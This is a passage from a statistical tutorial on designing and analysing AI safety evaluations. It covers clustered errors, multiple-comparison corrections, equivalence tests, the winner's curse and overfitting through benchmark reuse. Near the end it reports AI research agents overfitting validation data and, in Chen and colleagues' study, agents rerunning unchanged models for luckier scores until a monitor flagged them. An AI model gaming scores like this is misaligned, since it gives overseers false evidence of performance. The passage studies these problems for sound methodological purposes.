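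With one-way clustering on G clusters, V is a sum of G matrices, each built from one cluster's totals. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that V therefore has rank at most G, and often G − 1 because the totals sum to zero. With four checkpoints, we can estimate variation in only three independent combinations of the 12 effects. The estimated checkpoint variance is exactly zero in the other nine, so V has no inverse.

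Multiway clustering hides this problem without solving it, because the 200 prompts may give V full rank and the software then reports a result. But the checkpoint term still covers only three combinations of the 12 effects, and the rater term only seven. That leaves at least two combinations in which neither raters nor checkpoints seem to contribute any variance, and the Wald statistic gives these a lot of weight. Their estimated variance may even be negative after the subtractions in the CGM formula.

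A joint test can be unreliable even when V has an inverse. MacKinnon and colleagues report that cluster-robust Wald tests usually produce more false positives as the number of effects grows. They describe a correction for one-way clustering, which multiplies a critical value from the F distribution by

q(G − 1)/(G − q)

where q is the number of effects. It assumes equally large clusters and limited dependence within them. With 12 effects and 25 clusters, the 5% critical value for W rises from 21 to about 58. With three effects and four clusters, it rises from 7.8 to about 1,940, so the test can detect almost nothing. With four or more effects and four clusters, the correction doesn't exist.

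MacKinnon and colleagues prefer the wild cluster bootstrap, but it can't add information about checkpoints that isn't in the data. With few clusters, choosing one combination of the effects in advance, such as the average of all 12, is better. This requires only one variance, which can be estimated from four checkpoints about as well as the variance of a single effect. With 3 degrees of freedom, the interval for the average effect would extend 8 points on either side.

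### Three scaffolds, one baseline and six models

In the main study of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras compares three scaffolds with the same baseline, direct calls to the model. Map-reduce splits a task into parts and merges the answers, ReAct lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, and the multi-agent scaffold adds a critic to review the answer. The six models answered 2,617 test cases under all four conditions, and 60,112 scored responses remained after exclusions.

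The main analysis is a stacked regression with an indicator for each scaffold. It treats the models as fixed and clusters on test cases, so all results from the same case belong to one cluster, whichever scaffold or model produced them. A joint test rejects the hypothesis that all three scaffold effects are zero (χ² = 262 with 3 degrees of freedom). This test is reliable for claims about test cases because there are 2,617 clusters and only three effects.

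Pairing the two arms' results by case made the intervals narrower, because it removes much of the variation between cases. For ReAct, an interval that treats the arms as independent runs from −1.7 to +0.2 points, while one based on resampling whole cases runs from −1.2 to −0.2. Gringras also reran an analysis that varied the benchmarks, models and treatment of unreadable answers. In that analysis, switching from ordinary standard errors to ones clustered by case made 13 of 54 scaffold effects newly significant, and none lost significance.

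For map-reduce, the estimate is −7.3 points, with an interval of −8.1 to −6.4. The interval comes from 2,000 resamples of the test cases, each with the same six models. It therefore describes the average effect on these six models over further cases like the ones tested, with the four benchmarks in the same proportions. The effects on individual models were −15.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, −15.1 for DeepSeek V3.2, −6.9 for GPT-5.2, −6.1 for Mistral Large 2, +0.8 for Gemini 3 Pro and +0.9 for Llama 4. Only the GPT-5.2 effect is inside the interval. Leaving out Opus moves the overall estimate to −5.6, which is outside the interval.

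For a claim about leading models in general, the models are a random factor with six clusters. The last column of the table gives an approximate interval for that claim, calculated from the six models' effects, weighted equally, with 5 degrees of freedom.

| Scaffold | Effect (points) | 95% interval, models fixed | 95% interval, models random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 | −2.9 to +1.4 |
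| Multi-agent | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 | −3.9 to +2.3 |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 | −14.6 to +0.6 |

The map-reduce interval becomes about nine times as wide and includes zero. Gringras also concluded that ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are practically equivalent to direct calls, because their 90% intervals lie within 2 points of zero. This holds for the six models tested, but if models were treated as random, the 90% intervals would extend to −2.4 and −3.2 points, so the data don't establish equivalence for models in general.

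The two small effects are not independent findings either, since both are measured against the same baseline. If the direct scores were 0.8 points too high by chance, both scaffolds would look 0.8 points worse than they are. The ReAct and multi-agent effects have a correlation of about 0.8 across the six models, though six models are too few to measure it well. Both effects are no longer significant when Opus is left out.

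The average hides the most variation between models on sycophancy, which Gringras tested on five models. Map-reduce changed the share of non-sycophantic answers by +0.2 points overall, with a 90% interval of −1.5 to +2.1, but the changes for individual models ranged from −16.8 to +18.8. Treating models as random would widen the 90% interval to about −12 to +13. The narrow interval shows that the average over these five models is close to zero, which is of little use to a developer who deploys one of them. Because the models differ, Gringras recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold separately.

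## How should significance be judged across many dependent comparisons?

A correct standard error keeps the false positive rate of each test at 5%, but it doesn't limit the number of false positives in a set of tests. If none of the 12 interventions in the running example has any effect, we expect 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 false positives. Dependence between the tests doesn't change this number, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

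Dependence changes how false positives are spread across evaluations. The table compares 12 independent comparisons with 12 that share a control and therefore have a correlation of 0.5. It assumes normal errors and known standard errors.

| 12 interventions with no effect | Independent | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of false positives | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one | 46% | 32% |
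| Chance of three or more | 2% | 7% |

With a shared control, more evaluations have no false positives, but those with any tend to have several, because the control's error shifts all 12 effects together.

### Two error rates

The *familywise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests, called the family. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant. If an evaluator reports ten interventions as effective and one of them does nothing, the share is 10%. When no intervention has an effect, every significant result is a false positive, so the two rates are equal.

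In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, four equally good models answered the same 400 questions, and each of the six pairs was tested at the 5% level. Over 2,000 repetitions, the familywise error rate was 0.192 without correction and 0.042 with the Bonferroni correction described below. The uncorrected rate is lower than the 0.265 expected from six independent tests because comparisons that share a model are correlated.

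Mandujano Reyes also ran a single analysis of variance to test for any difference between the four models, which rejected the null hypothesis 5.2% of the time. This overall test is a good first step but gives limited protection. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, distinguishes *weak* control of the familywise error rate, which holds only if every null hypothesis is true, from *strong* control, which holds however many are false. Suppose one of 12 interventions works very well. The overall test will almost certainly be significant, but it will not limit false positives among the other 11 if the evaluator then tests each intervention at the 5% level. Mandujano Reyes therefore recommends following the overall test with corrected pairwise tests.

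The analyst also has to decide which tests form a family. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), a guide for applied economists, advises correcting whenever several tests bear on one theory, and justifying the choice in the research design. For an evaluation, the family should include every comparison that could have produced the headline result. If the abstract will name whichever interventions worked, the family should include all 12, even those the final paper barely mentions.

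### Procedures that start from p-values

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 12 tests at the 5% level, a p-value must be at most 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042 to be significant. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the familywise error rate is at most 5%, however the tests depend on each other.

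Holm's procedure is never worse than the Bonferroni correction. With 12 comparisons, it sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose N of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first rejects one of them, none of the N has been rejected before, so at least N hypotheses remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/N. A false positive therefore requires at least one of their N p-values to be no greater than 0.05/N, which has a probability of at most 5%.

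The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure limits the false discovery rate. If we call every p-value up to t significant across m comparisons, we expect at most m × t false positives. Dividing this by the number of significant results estimates the share that are false. The procedure uses the largest t that keeps this estimate at or below 5%. In practice, we find the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 0.05/m, then reject the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values.

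Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for a form of positive dependence in which a small p-value for a true null hypothesis doesn't make large p-values elsewhere more likely. One-sided tests against a shared control meet this condition if the averages are normally distributed with known variances. Two-sided tests don't meet it in general, although serious violations of the 5% limit seem to be rare in practice. When all pairs of interventions are compared, some comparisons are negatively correlated, because overestimating intervention B raises the estimate of B − A and lowers that of C − B.

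The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between tests. It divides the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 12 tests, the divisor is about 3.1.

Suppose the six smallest of 12 p-values are 0.001, 0.002, 0.0048, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.040, and the rest are above 0.05.

| Procedure | Limits | Dependence allowed | Significant results |
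|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Each test's own error rate | Any | 6 |
| Bonferroni | Familywise error rate | Any | 2 |
| Holm | Familywise error rate | Any | 3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery rate | None, or positive | 5 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | False discovery rate | Any | 2 |

Bonferroni and Holm allow any dependence between the p-values, but each p-value must still be valid by itself. Both methods rely on very small p-values, which are the least reliable when there are few clusters or the average isn't normally distributed.

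The false discovery rate suits screening, where the evaluator will retest the significant comparisons on new clusters. It is a poor basis for a final claim when the comparisons are strongly dependent, because it is an average over evaluations. A rate of 5% is compatible with 19 evaluations with no false discoveries and a twentieth in which every discovery is false. An evaluator can also loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by adding interventions that are sure to work. With five of these added to the 12, the smallest of the original p-values would need to be below 0.018 instead of 0.0042.

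### What correction does to real rankings

Mandujano Reyes applied these corrections to six open models of about seven billion parameters, tested on the same 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly without correction and three after Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three, Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, was no longer significant under Bonferroni when a mixed model replaced the paired tests (p = 0.0034, threshold 0.0033). So two reasonable analyses can disagree about a borderline pair even when both apply the same correction.

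Larger benchmarks have the same problem when models have similar scores. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared the published accuracies of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. Only the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were of interest, but Chandrahas used Holm's procedure to correct for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Five of the eight gaps were significant after correction. The other three, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were significant only without it. Because only total scores were public, the tests could not pair the models by question, and a paired analysis might have separated more of them.

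### Using the dependence

The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence between comparisons, so it loses some power when they are positively correlated. Dunnett's test (1955) compares several treatments with a shared control. It assumes independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance in every arm. Under these assumptions, the arm sizes determine the correlations between comparisons, and the test uses those correlations to calculate the exact critical value for the largest t statistic. With 12 equally large arms and a known variance, the critical value is 2.77, compared with 2.87 for Bonferroni. Dunnett's test is slightly conservative if similar interventions push the correlation above one half, and slightly too lenient if some correlations are below one half.

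The *maximum-statistic method* instead estimates the dependence from the data. Tests that share one critical value produce a false positive only if the largest |t| among the true null hypotheses exceeds that value. We therefore need the distribution of the largest |t|, which a bootstrap can simulate.

Chiang, Kato and Sasaki (2020), in *Inference for High-Dimensional Exchangeable Arrays*, developed such a bootstrap for multiway clustered data. Applied to the running example, it has five steps:

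1. For each intervention, average the paired differences within every prompt, every rater and every checkpoint. Subtract the intervention's overall average from each of these cluster averages.
2. Draw one standard normal number, called a multiplier, for each of the 200 prompts, 8 raters and 4 checkpoints. All 12 interventions use the same multipliers.
3. For each intervention, multiply every cluster's deviation by that cluster's multiplier. Average the results within each factor and add up the three averages.
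4. Divide each intervention's sum by its standard error and record the largest absolute value among the 12.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times. The value that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below is the critical value for all 12 comparisons.

Sharing the multipliers across comparisons preserves their dependence. If two interventions do well on the same checkpoints, a large multiplier for one of those checkpoints moves both of their sums in the same direction. The analyst doesn't need to calculate or invert the covariance matrix of the comparisons.

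The small table of interventions A and B in the previous section shows one round. A's prompt averages deviate by 2, 0 and −2 and its rater averages by 1 and −1. For B, the deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and −1 for prompts, and again 1 and −1 for raters. Suppose the multipliers are 1.2, −0.3 and 0.5 for the prompts and 0.4 and −1.0 for the raters. A's sum is

(2.4 + 0 − 1.0)/3 + (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 1.17

and B's is 0.68. Dividing by standard errors of 1.18 and 0.82 gives 0.99 and 0.84, so this round records 0.99.

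Each standard error here is the square root of the sum of the one-way variances, without the subtraction in the CGM formula. For the final intervals, Chiang, Kato and Sasaki apply the usual small-sample factor to each one-way variance.

A *step-down* version, which economists call the Romano–Wolf procedure, has slightly more power. After rejecting some hypotheses, it recalculates the critical value from the maximum test statistic over the remaining ones and tests those again. *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) combines this procedure with the wild bootstrap for clustered data.

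### How many clusters the method needs

The theory allows more comparisons than clusters because its error bound depends on the number of comparisons only through a logarithm. But the bound contains the seventh power of that logarithm, divided by the number of clusters in the smallest factor. With 12 comparisons, 200 prompts and the unknown constants set to 1, the bound would be useful only if the smallest factor had well over a million clusters. Simulations are therefore a better guide to the sample size.

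The next table gives the share of simulations in which all the 95% intervals contained their true values, for two factors with equal numbers of clusters.

| Clusters per factor | 25 effects | 50 effects | 100 effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 93.6% | 93.0% | 92.1% |
| 50 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| 100 | 94.9% | 94.2% | 95.2% |

With three factors of 25 clusters each, coverage was between 94.2% and 94.8%. Chiang, Kato and Sasaki did not test fewer than 25 clusters per factor.

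With four checkpoints, the method is likely to produce too many false positives. Conditional on the data, each simulated ratio in step 4 follows a standard normal distribution exactly, because the multipliers are normal and the standard error is held fixed. The critical value for 12 comparisons therefore can't exceed Bonferroni's 2.87, however few clusters there are. But the critical value from the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is 3.18 even for a single test.

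The theory also requires the cluster averages to vary in every factor for every comparison, whereas the CGM estimator requires them to vary in only one.

The gain in power is often small as well. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated small evaluations in which 3 to 20 models or prompts shared the same test items, without rater or checkpoint clusters. On continuous scores, Romano–Wolf singled out the best condition in 41.5% of simulations and Holm in 40.5%. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf from 30 items upwards. For fewer items, the recommendation is Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm for comparisons between all pairs. (When every comparison is with the same control, Shaffer's procedure is identical to Holm's.)

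Rare harms are an exception to this advice. If any condition has fewer than five observations of the rarer outcome, Arawjo prefers Shaffer's procedure for all comparisons, because Romano–Wolf can then produce too many false positives. Maximum-statistic intervals for yes-or-no scores also missed their 95% target in small samples. The intervals all contained their true differences at once in only 78% of simulations with 15 items and 88% with 30.

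### Few clusters and many tests

Correcting for many tests requires critical values further out in the tail, where the t distribution with few degrees of freedom differs most from the normal. The table uses the usual rule for degrees of freedom.

| Clusters in the smallest factor | Critical value, 1 test | Critical value, 12 tests with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.18 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 4.2 |
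| 25 | 2.06 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | 2.9 |

In the running example, the half-width of each interval grows from 11 to 27 points, so only a very large effect could be significant. With 3 degrees of freedom, tail probabilities fall roughly as the inverse cube of the critical value, so multiplying the number of tests by eight roughly doubles the critical value. For 150 tests, the critical value would be about 19, compared with 3.6 under the normal distribution.

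Permutation tests have a similar limit. With four training runs per arm, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2.9%, far above the 0.42% Bonferroni threshold for 12 tests. Getting below that threshold requires at least six runs per arm.

Resampling does not easily solve this problem. *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for p-values and confidence intervals* (2021) recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure for medical trials that randomize whole clusters and measure several outcomes. But it finds no obvious way to add small-sample corrections to the procedure efficiently, and leaves open whether the approach extends to trials with several arms.

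A stronger assumption narrows the intervals further. If the errors of all 13 conditions vary equally between checkpoints and are independent, the evaluator can pool the 12 comparisons to estimate one common variance. The checkpoint part of that estimate has 12 × 3 = 36 degrees of freedom instead of 3. Dunnett's critical value is then about 2.9 and the half-width about 10 points, less than half the Bonferroni half-width without pooling. However, the interval will be too narrow for an intervention whose effect varies unusually strongly between checkpoints. This is a real risk when a list mixes mild wording changes with new scaffolds, so the evaluator should pool only interventions of a similar type.

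The simplest remedy is to test fewer comparisons. An evaluator with four checkpoints can name one primary comparison in advance, test it at the full 5% level, and present the other 11 as exploratory.

### The cost of missing a harmful intervention

All these procedures reduce false positives by accepting more false negatives. According to Hemerik, one reason researchers usually consider false positives worse is that a significant result gets published and noticed, while researchers claim nothing from a non-significant one. In a safety evaluation, however, people may act on a non-significant result. For example, a developer may release a new scaffold if it shows no significant increase in harm.

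Suppose an intervention raises harm by 10 points and the standard error is 3.4 points. The table shows how often a two-sided test would detect the increase.

| Reference distribution | 1 test | 12 tests with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83% | 52% |
| t with 3 degrees of freedom | 51% | 8% |

With four checkpoints and the full correction, the evaluator would miss this intervention more than nine times out of ten. Claims that an intervention reduces harm should still have to pass the familywise correction, but signs that it increases harm should prompt a closer look if they pass a looser threshold, even though some will be false alarms.

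### Testing for acceptable safety

For release decisions, it is better to reverse the burden of proof with a *non-inferiority test*. The null hypothesis is that the intervention raises harm by at least some margin, such as 2 points, and the evaluator rejects it only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is below 2. A false positive now means approving an intervention that does unacceptable harm, so correcting for many tests guards against that error by making approval harder. Weak data also make approval harder. With four checkpoints, the upper limit lies about 8 points above the estimate, so an intervention would need an estimated *reduction* of more than about 6 points to pass.

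An *equivalence test* sets a margin on both sides. It is the right test for showing that nothing important has changed, for example when a shorter system prompt or a cheaper filter is meant to replace the current one. Hemerik describes the usual method, which runs two one-sided tests, one against a difference of +2 points or more and one against a difference of −2 points or lower. Both must be significant at the 5% level to establish equivalence, which is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie entirely within the margins. The two tests need no multiple-comparison correction, because the true difference can't be beyond both margins at once.

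In the running example, even an estimate of zero establishes equivalence only if the margin is more than 8 points. If the evaluator wants to report whichever of 12 interventions are equivalent to the control, the Bonferroni correction raises this minimum to 21 points. The evaluator has to choose the margin beforehand, based on how large a difference would matter in use, because any interval can be made to show equivalence if the margin is chosen to fit it.

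Release criteria need no correction for multiple comparisons when every test must succeed, for the same reason as the two one-sided tests. If a release has to pass a non-inferiority test in each of five hazard categories, each test can use the full 5% level, because an unacceptable release is worse than the margin in at least one category and has at most a 5% chance of passing there. A correction is necessary when any one success is enough for a claim.

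## What changes when earlier results decide which interventions are tested next?

Corrections for multiple tests suit a list of interventions that the evaluator fixed before seeing any scores, but safety teams often try a system prompt, read the scores, then rewrite the system prompt and test it on the same prompts, raters and checkpoints. Suppose the running example's eight raters like brief apologies more than most raters do. The first intervention makes the model apologize a little and scores well, so the team writes a second one that makes it apologize a lot. The second scores even better, partly because the team has unknowingly designed it for these eight raters.

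The resulting error is a bias, and no variance estimator removes it. The CGM, jackknife and bootstrap standard errors depend only on deviations from an average, so shifting every difference by four points does not change them.

### The best of 12

Choosing the best result causes bias even with a fixed list. Suppose none of the 12 interventions has any effect and the team reports the best one. If the estimates were independent, the reported intervention would look 1.63 standard errors, or about 5.5 points, better than it is on average, because 1.63 is the mean of the largest of 12 independent standard normal variables. With a shared control, the estimates have a correlation of 0.5. Half of each estimate's variance is then common to all 12 and doesn't affect which is largest, so the average bias falls to 1.63 × √0.5 = 1.15 standard errors, or 3.9 points. In about 16% of such evaluations, the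 reported intervention looks significantly better than the control, compared with 2.5% for a single intervention named in advance.

The bias shrinks if one intervention is far better than the rest. It also depends on the estimand. If the claim is limited to these raters and checkpoints, the bias comes only from chance variation in the sampled prompts and is less than half as large.

Statisticians call this problem the *winner's curse*. Intervals that cover all 12 effects at once also cover the winner's, but they are wider than necessary when one intervention is clearly ahead. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes an alternative by Andrews and colleagues, which uses the distribution of the winner's estimate given that it won. These intervals can become infinitely long when the top interventions are close, so Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid of the two approaches. *A Flexible Defense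 Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a correction that allows any dependence between the interventions. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds randomness to the choice of winner. All of these methods correct for choosing from a known set of interventions, not for inventing new ones in response to the scores.

### Why a sequence is worse than a list

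Suppose a team tests m small changes to a system prompt, none of which has any effect. It keeps every change that seems to help and then tests the kept changes together. For simplicity, let the m estimates be independent and let their errors add up when the team combines the changes. About half of the changes survive, and each looks 0.8 standard errors better than it is. The combination's bias grows in proportion to the number of changes kept, but its standard error grows only with the square root of that number, so the combination looks better than it is by about 0.56√m of its own standard errors.

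| Changes tested | Bias of the best single change (standard errors) | Bias of the combination (standard errors) | Bonferroni critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.6 |

With 50 changes, the combination is the 51st test, and its test statistic exceeds the critical value for 51 tests on average. The Bonferroni correction fails because it accounts only for the tests the team ran. The team used the scores to choose this combination from 2⁵⁰ possible ones, any of which it might have tested.

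### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give a procedure for checking many such choices against the same held-out data. Applied to prompts, it lets the team use a development set freely but reach the held-out set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. The team submits an intervention, and the algorithm calculates its average score on both sets.
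2. If the averages differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, the algorithm returns the development average. The team learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise provides *differential privacy*, which means changing any one held-out prompt hardly alters the probability of any answer, so the team can't learn enough about individual prompts to fit them. While the budget lasts, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the truth with high probability, however the team picks its interventions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out prompts, as long as few of the questions reveal overfitting.

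In an experiment by Dwork and colleagues, an analyst started with 10,000 variables that had no relation to the outcome. The analyst kept those whose correlation with the outcome had the same sign in the training and holdout data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Measured on the same holdout data of 10,000 observations, the classifier's accuracy was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this error, and in a second experiment it still let the analyst find variables that predicted the outcome.

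The main drawback is the large sample size required. For 12 interventions scored from 0 to 1, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about a million held-out prompts. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use and chose looser settings in their experiments, but they did not prove that the guarantee holds under those settings.

### The Ladder

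Developers often need to know only which submission is best so far. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard for this purpose. It releases a new score, rounded, only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With k submissions and n test items, its error is at most of the order of

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

An attacker who sees exact scores can cause an error of order √(k/n) by combining random submissions that happened to score well, much like the team that combines useless changes. The Ladder's error bound grows far more slowly with k, but developers get no separate score for a submission that fails to beat the best, so they can't tell how far it fell short.

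Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin to one standard error of the paired difference. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo competition, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. A safety team could use the multiway standard error as the margin (about 3.4 points in the running example), although no theorem covers that variant.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce the feedback to one bit, which indicates whether the submission improved on the best so far. For up to 50 submissions and seven improvements on 5,000 test items, their intervals are ±2.4 points for the first score and ±4.7 points for the seventh. With 200 prompts, the same formula gives about ±12 and ±23.5 points.

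These guarantees assume independent observations. Scores on separate prompts can meet that assumption if raters and checkpoints are fixed, but not if they are random. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer, 2022) shows that differential privacy still protects against overfitting under some kinds of dependence. But the protection can be much weaker. According to *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025), efficient methods can answer about n² adaptive questions from n independent observations, but known methods can answer only about n when the observations are correlated. For a claim about checkpoints in general, the running example has four independent observations, and no feedback rule can compensate for having so few.

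### Have reused benchmarks led to overfitting?

Early evidence suggested that reusing test sets rarely caused severe overfitting. Around 2018, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two heavily reused benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy was lower on the new images, by 3% to 15% for CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% for ImageNet. But the drop came mainly from a difference between the old and new images, and the models kept their ranking. A 2019 analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little severe overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because researchers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder.

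Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks to measure the effect of tuning on the test set. Choosing the best of 30 settings this way inflated scores on every benchmark, though often by less than other sources of noise. Rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set, but comparing a model tuned there with one tuned elsewhere was unfair. A safety team makes a comparison of this kind when it tunes the intervention on the evaluation's prompts but does not tune the control.

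AI agents that do research sometimes overfit their validation data. In the experiments of Bertran and colleagues, agents with one-bit feedback did as well as agents that saw full scores. When agents had direct access to the validation data and instructions to maximize the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce the method from a description of at most 64 tokens. Reproducing a method from a short description is a useful test for overfitting to individual examples, but it would miss the apology problem, because "apologize more" fits easily within the limit.

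Safety evaluations also tend to report several scores, such as one per hazard category. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that reporting several scores can undo the Ladder's protection, because a submission that fails on one criterion may set a record on another. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. When the leaderboard released only new records for the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials. When the leaderboard also revealed the scores of every submission that no earlier one beat on all criteria, the rate was 95%. These attacks were deliberate, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary development has the same effect.

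### Submitting many and publishing one

A developer can exploit the winner's curse without learning anything from the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test models privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Singh and colleagues measured the benefit by submitting the same checkpoint twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is well within the margin of error, but a developer who can choose between two such scores will publish the higher one. Singh and colleagues, some of whom had entered their own models, recommend publishing every score and limiting the number of private variants.

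Messing estimates what a developer gains by picking the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants. The estimate multiplies the expected maximum of 27 standard normal variables, about 2, by the standard deviation of a score. With one judge model and one wording of its instructions, the gain was 56 rating points. Averaging over three judges and five wordings reduced it to 32. Collecting more matches doesn't replace averaging. At 3,464 matches per model, Messing projects a gain of 41 points with one judge and wording but only 7 with the averaged scores. Averaging works by reducing noise, so it doesn't stop a developer from tuning a model to a preference that all three judges share.

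Both problems arose in safety work by Chen and colleagues, whose automated researchers saw a score for each benchmark, shared a leaderboard and built on each other's methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 scores is biased upwards. A monitor also flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of these were reruns of an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

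### What a safety team can do

The best remedy is a final test on clusters not used in development. Which clusters have to be new depends on where the bias came from. In the running example, each source of error contributes to the winner's 3.9-point bias in proportion to its share of the variance. The table shows how much bias remains, on average, when the team retests the best of 12 ineffective interventions against the control. Every retest uses new responses and scores.

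| New in the final test | Reuse that it repairs | Bias left (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses and scores only | Lucky responses, including lucky reruns | 3.8 |
| Prompts | Tuning to the development prompts | 3.1 |
| Raters | Tuning to the raters' tastes | 2.7 |
| Training runs | Tuning to quirks of the checkpoints | 1.7 |
| Prompts, raters and training runs | All of these | 0 |

Holding back prompts is probably the easiest of these remedies, but it removes only about a fifth of the bias here. Removing all of it requires a final test that shares no cluster of any random factor with the development data. Chiang, Kato and colleagues (2019) split data on the same principle in *Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning*. They fit preliminary models on one block and estimate the effect on another with no rows or columns in common, because only such blocks are independent.

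Splitting existing data this way leaves little for the final test. If the team reserved half of each factor, the test would have 100 prompts, 4 raters and 2 checkpoints, which is an eighth of the scores and too few checkpoints for a useful interval. The team will therefore probably need new training runs. If it can do 12, it should use perhaps four for development and eight for the final test. With so few development runs, it may choose the second-best intervention, but the final test will still give an unbiased estimate of that intervention's effect.

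Preregistration requires the team to write down the intervention, the main outcome, the random factors and the analysis before the final test, so it can't choose among them afterwards. This doesn't remove a bias that is already in the design. Chen and colleagues had their agents freeze a description of each method before seeing its score, which prevents them from reinterpreting the method to suit the score but leaves the best of 150 scores as biased as before. To address that bias, they chose among the leading methods on a held-out benchmark, which they therefore count as validation data, and used a separate automated multi-turn audit as the test.

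A final test works only once if the team sees its scores. If the team revises the intervention after it fails, the final clusters become development clusters. A team that expects to need several attempts can have someone else run the test and report only "pass" or "fail", stopping at the first pass. Before its third attempt, the team knows only that the first two failed, so the scores can't guide the design beyond that. A Bonferroni correction for the number of attempts planned in advance is then enough. With eight checkpoints and three attempts, the critical value rises from 2.4 to 3.1.
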